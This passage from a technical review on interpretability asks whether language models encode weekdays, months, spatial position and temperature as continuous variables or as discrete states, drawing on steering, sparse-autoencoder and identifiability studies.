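Time of day is the most obvious variable that could fill the space between weekdays on the ring. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama on sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days, and examined the activation at the weekday. The main direction for clock time was 88 degrees from the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

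A small shift along the ring remained, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. It was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented the week evenly, each hour would span about 2.1 degrees, so the largest shift would equal about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

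The response test gave a clearer result. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the activation up to halfway along the ring to the next or previous day, which would be a twelve-hour shift if the ring tracked time continuously through the week. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, with its component along the ring removed, changed the prediction by −1.8 or +1.1 hours. Llama represents the time of day as a separate variable from the weekday.

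The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. If a network represented "Tuesday or Thursday" by averaging the two days' activations, the result would point towards Wednesday, at 0.62 of the ring's radius. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that favour one of two days to different degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became more balanced, the activation moved inwards along one of the two days' spokes, the lines from the ring's centre to each day. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle from the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of a day. Once the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

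Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly. This experiment examined the final full stop, so its result may not hold in natural text, where the weekday was hard to read from positions after its own token.

In natural text, weekday activations form seven separate clusters around the ring once the effect of the preceding text is removed. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and used a third of them to find the ring's plane. In the rest, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so the ring seemed filled. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text. When they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven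 weekdays, the whole ring moved from one text to another but hardly turned. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left the clusters separate.

These experiments could still miss some intermediate values. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "Tuesday night" the word "night" can't affect the activation at "Tuesday". The excerpts all end at the weekday, so they can include "late on Tuesday" but not "Tuesday night". A point between Tuesday and Wednesday might appear at a later token, where the ring is too faint for the point to be visible.

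### Two rings in one question

The two studies got opposite results partly because they intervened in different places. On prompts like "What day is two days after Monday?", the model's activations form one ring at the word "Monday" and another at the last token, where the model prepares its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer at layer 28. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on these prompts, the response was smooth when they steered the answer in late layers but had steps when they steered "Monday" at layer 2. Steering at "Monday" stopped working by layer 22, and steering at the last token had no effect until layer 18.

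This explains the smooth result without assuming an error in either experiment. The smooth response reflects how the last layers turn activations into probabilities, while the steps reflect how the rest of the network uses a weekday it has read. The steps are more relevant to whether the network has a continuous weekday feature.

Gupta and colleagues list several limits. Nobody yet knows what causes plateaus, or how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity of the arcs might depend on the curve they fitted, though that possibility is a reason not to trust fitted curves. Above all, they studied only weekdays, which have just seven values and may be the variable for which separate states are most likely.

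The weekday results, however, fit the ordinary sparse model well. Each day's spoke is a fixed direction along which strength varies, which is what a latent represents. The seven directions lie in one plane instead of each having its own dimension, but one latent per day would still match the network's states.

### A circle that the sum doesn't use

A model could represent the months as a ring and still not use that ring to count months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" For steps of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours on a 24-hour clock.

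To find where the model represents each quantity, the researchers trained small subspaces for exchanging that quantity between prompts. For example, copying the part of the activation that represents the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. These exchanges worked at the last token until layer 18. After that layer's *MLP* (the part of the layer that contains its neurons), exchanging the starting month mostly failed, and exchanging the answer began to work. So the model combines the month and the number of steps at layer 18.

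Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 they found an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it was 6 + 8 = 14, since August is the eighth month. When they copied the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the second month. When they copied the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from months into addition gave the predicted sum, with or without an extra hundred, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

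The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model's representations of them produced different numbers when copied into an addition prompt. They would have been identical if the model had rotated around a ring of months. On month questions the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), copying the representation produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had failed to convert the sum into a month.

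The model also uses circles to compute the sum, but they don't follow the calendar. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit counting in tens and include those of the number helix. At layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer, perform most of the computation. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons only cut it to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. A code with such neurons suits whole numbers, and it is unclear how they would respond to a month halfway between August and September.

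The finding covers one model and only questions that ask for addition. Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how the sum becomes a month again, and they had to set the waves at ten times their usual strength to steer the answer. Still, the finding limits what one can infer from a ring. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads rotate the curve for the character count to compare it with the line width, so the computation uses the curve's shape. In Llama, the ring of months holds the input and the ring of answers appears near the end, but the model doesn't add by rotating either ring.

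### Rings made of separate words

A network can also form a ring when its inputs contain no continuous variable. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists of ones and zeros that record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month is therefore a separate feature, either present or absent. The network compresses each list into fewer numbers and rebuilds it with a ReLU, as in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When the network compressed each list into 1,000 numbers, the months formed a ring in calendar order.

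Karkada and colleagues traced the same ring to word statistics in embeddings. Prieto and colleagues also show what a network with a nonlinear step gains from it. Overlap between features can help when the features occur together, whereas in the usual account of superposition it is noise that the ReLU removes. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, so an active "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If all the months are present, their contributions nearly cancel.

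Arranging the months in a ring also allows smaller weights. Giving each of the twelve months its own direction of length one makes the squared weights add up to 12, while projecting all twelve onto a plane needs a total of only 2, or a squared length of 1/6 per month. Suppose the months' activity in a passage, measured from its average, follows one wave a year with a peak of 1 in December. December's own direction then supplies 1/6 of its reconstruction, and the other eleven months supply 5/6. Training that penalizes large weights can therefore favour the ring. A network with more room no longer needs this arrangement. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed layer, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the ring disappeared.

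They call a feature *presence-coding* if it marks whether a discrete property holds, and *value-coding* if it carries a number that a linear readout can recover. To find out which kind produced a shape, they ask whether the shape follows from which features occur together. The ring of months does, but a map of the United States also appeared in the embeddings of a network they trained on data where no two cities were correlated. The network's task was to answer whether one American city lies north-west of another. A linear probe predicted the locations of cities it had not been fitted on with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

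This test works in clean cases, but such cases are rare in language. Years that are close together occur in the same texts, and a model also has reasons to compare years. Correlation can therefore explain a curve that the network also uses as a scale, and Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in realistic models to future work. Their result does show that a ring of weekdays or months is not enough to conclude that a model treats them as continuous, since separate features would produce the same ring.

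### Variables that really are continuous

Position in space has no natural discrete values, so it is a better test than weekdays. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, studied Dora-VAE, a model that encodes a 3D object as thousands of short vectors, each tied to a point on the object. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents, an average of eight of them active, on vectors from 53,000 objects. Although three numbers are enough to specify a point's position, most latents were active in stripes along one axis, either in a single region or in several regions spaced at intervals.

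Miao and colleagues conclude that the model represents position as a set of on and off states. In 848,000 trials, they removed latents from the vectors in steps of 5% and measured how much worse the rebuilt object became. The error usually stayed low at first, rose sharply in a narrow range and then levelled off. The latents with the greatest effect had the sharpest jumps. Removing a latent also made parts of an object vanish and appear elsewhere, whereas a continuous coordinate might have made them slide.

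Both observations have another explanation. The SAE has 512 latents and allows only about eight to be active at once, which is enough to explain why it tiles a continuous variable. The stripes may come from the input, because Dora-VAE receives each point's position as a *positional encoding*, typically a set of waves of different lengths. A latent aligned with such a wave would be active on its crests, which form evenly spaced stripes. The last-digit latents for years similarly repeat every ten years.

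Jumps don't require discrete states either. Wurgaft and colleagues saw them with a variable that is certainly continuous, the position of a car in a simple game. They trained a small network to predict the next picture in the game, in which the car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The network's activations over 100 runs traced a curve. When they steered from one position to another along the curve, the predicted pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. Removing an SAE latent also moves an activation in a straight line, so a jump there may show only that the path has left the curve.

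The car comes closest to passing both tests. It takes positions throughout its range, and points on the curve between two positions produce pictures of the car between those positions. However, the network is tiny, with 64 numbers per activation, and its only task is to draw a car in the right place. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and in outputs. This adds little, because they defined the output as probabilities computed from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so the two sets of distances were likely to agree.

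Colour and temperature would be natural next cases to test in language models, and Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work. Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes from "freezing" towards "burning" when they steered Llama between averages for neighbouring temperatures at layer 19, well before the output. Numerical temperatures would allow a stricter test than weekdays, because the intermediate values exist. One could fit a curve to the activations for 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, move an early activation to the curve's point for 15, and compare the output with that for a prompt that mentions 15 degrees. If the network had only separate states, the output would match one neighbouring temperature until the activation crossed a boundary, then switch to the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on the numbers ending in 3 already covers occupancy for whole numbers.

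### Do tiles count as atoms?

If a variable's values are separate states, an SAE might recover them as a unique set of features. Peng and colleagues prove that such a set can exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M. A second dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly must be identical to the first if it has the same M and K, if it uses fewer than K features per activation, or if it has fewer than M features and uses fewer than 2K per activation. They therefore call the features *atomic*.

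The theorem requires independent directions, which rules out a tiled circle, but tiles on a curve that bends through many dimensions could meet this requirement. The theorem also requires that, for every set of K features, there are inputs that use only those features, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

Mutually exclusive tiles fail this condition. For K = 2, if the features Tuesday and Thursday are never active together, a plot of one feature's strength against the other's has every input on one of two lines, the axes, so the combination isn't rich. The same argument applies to any larger K, because some set of K features will include both days. Overlapping tiles are only slightly better. If eight latents cover a circle of hues and only neighbours are active together, only 8 of the 28 pairs occur.

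Whether tiles exclude one another depends on what the activation describes. A vector for a whole text, as in the models that Peng and colleagues studied, can represent both Tuesday and Thursday, but a token has only one character count, and an image patch of a single colour has only one hue.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so features that fail it could still be unique. Tiles on an evenly filled circle aren't unique, because they work equally well after any rotation. For seven separate weekdays, a rotation would make each day need two active latents instead of one, so sparsity determines the positions of those latents.

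Peng and colleagues' result that larger SAEs recover more of the common features needs a weaker assumption about combinations of features, which is that in any pair, each feature is sometimes active without the other. Exclusive tiles meet this assumption, so their exclusivity wouldn't stop a larger SAE from keeping them, provided that the tiles are fixed features.

Latents for a continuous variable would not persist as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary can divide the variable into narrower ranges. In the exact code for a circle, doubling the number of latents halves the range of each. A narrow latent whose range lies wholly inside a wide one's is active on half of the inputs that activate the wide one, so its F1 against the wide one is only 0.67. Peng and colleagues tested recovery on hierarchies of prefixes, geography and species, which are discrete. Measuring whether latents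 for years, hues or character counts persist as SAEs grow would test their theory where it is most likely to fail.
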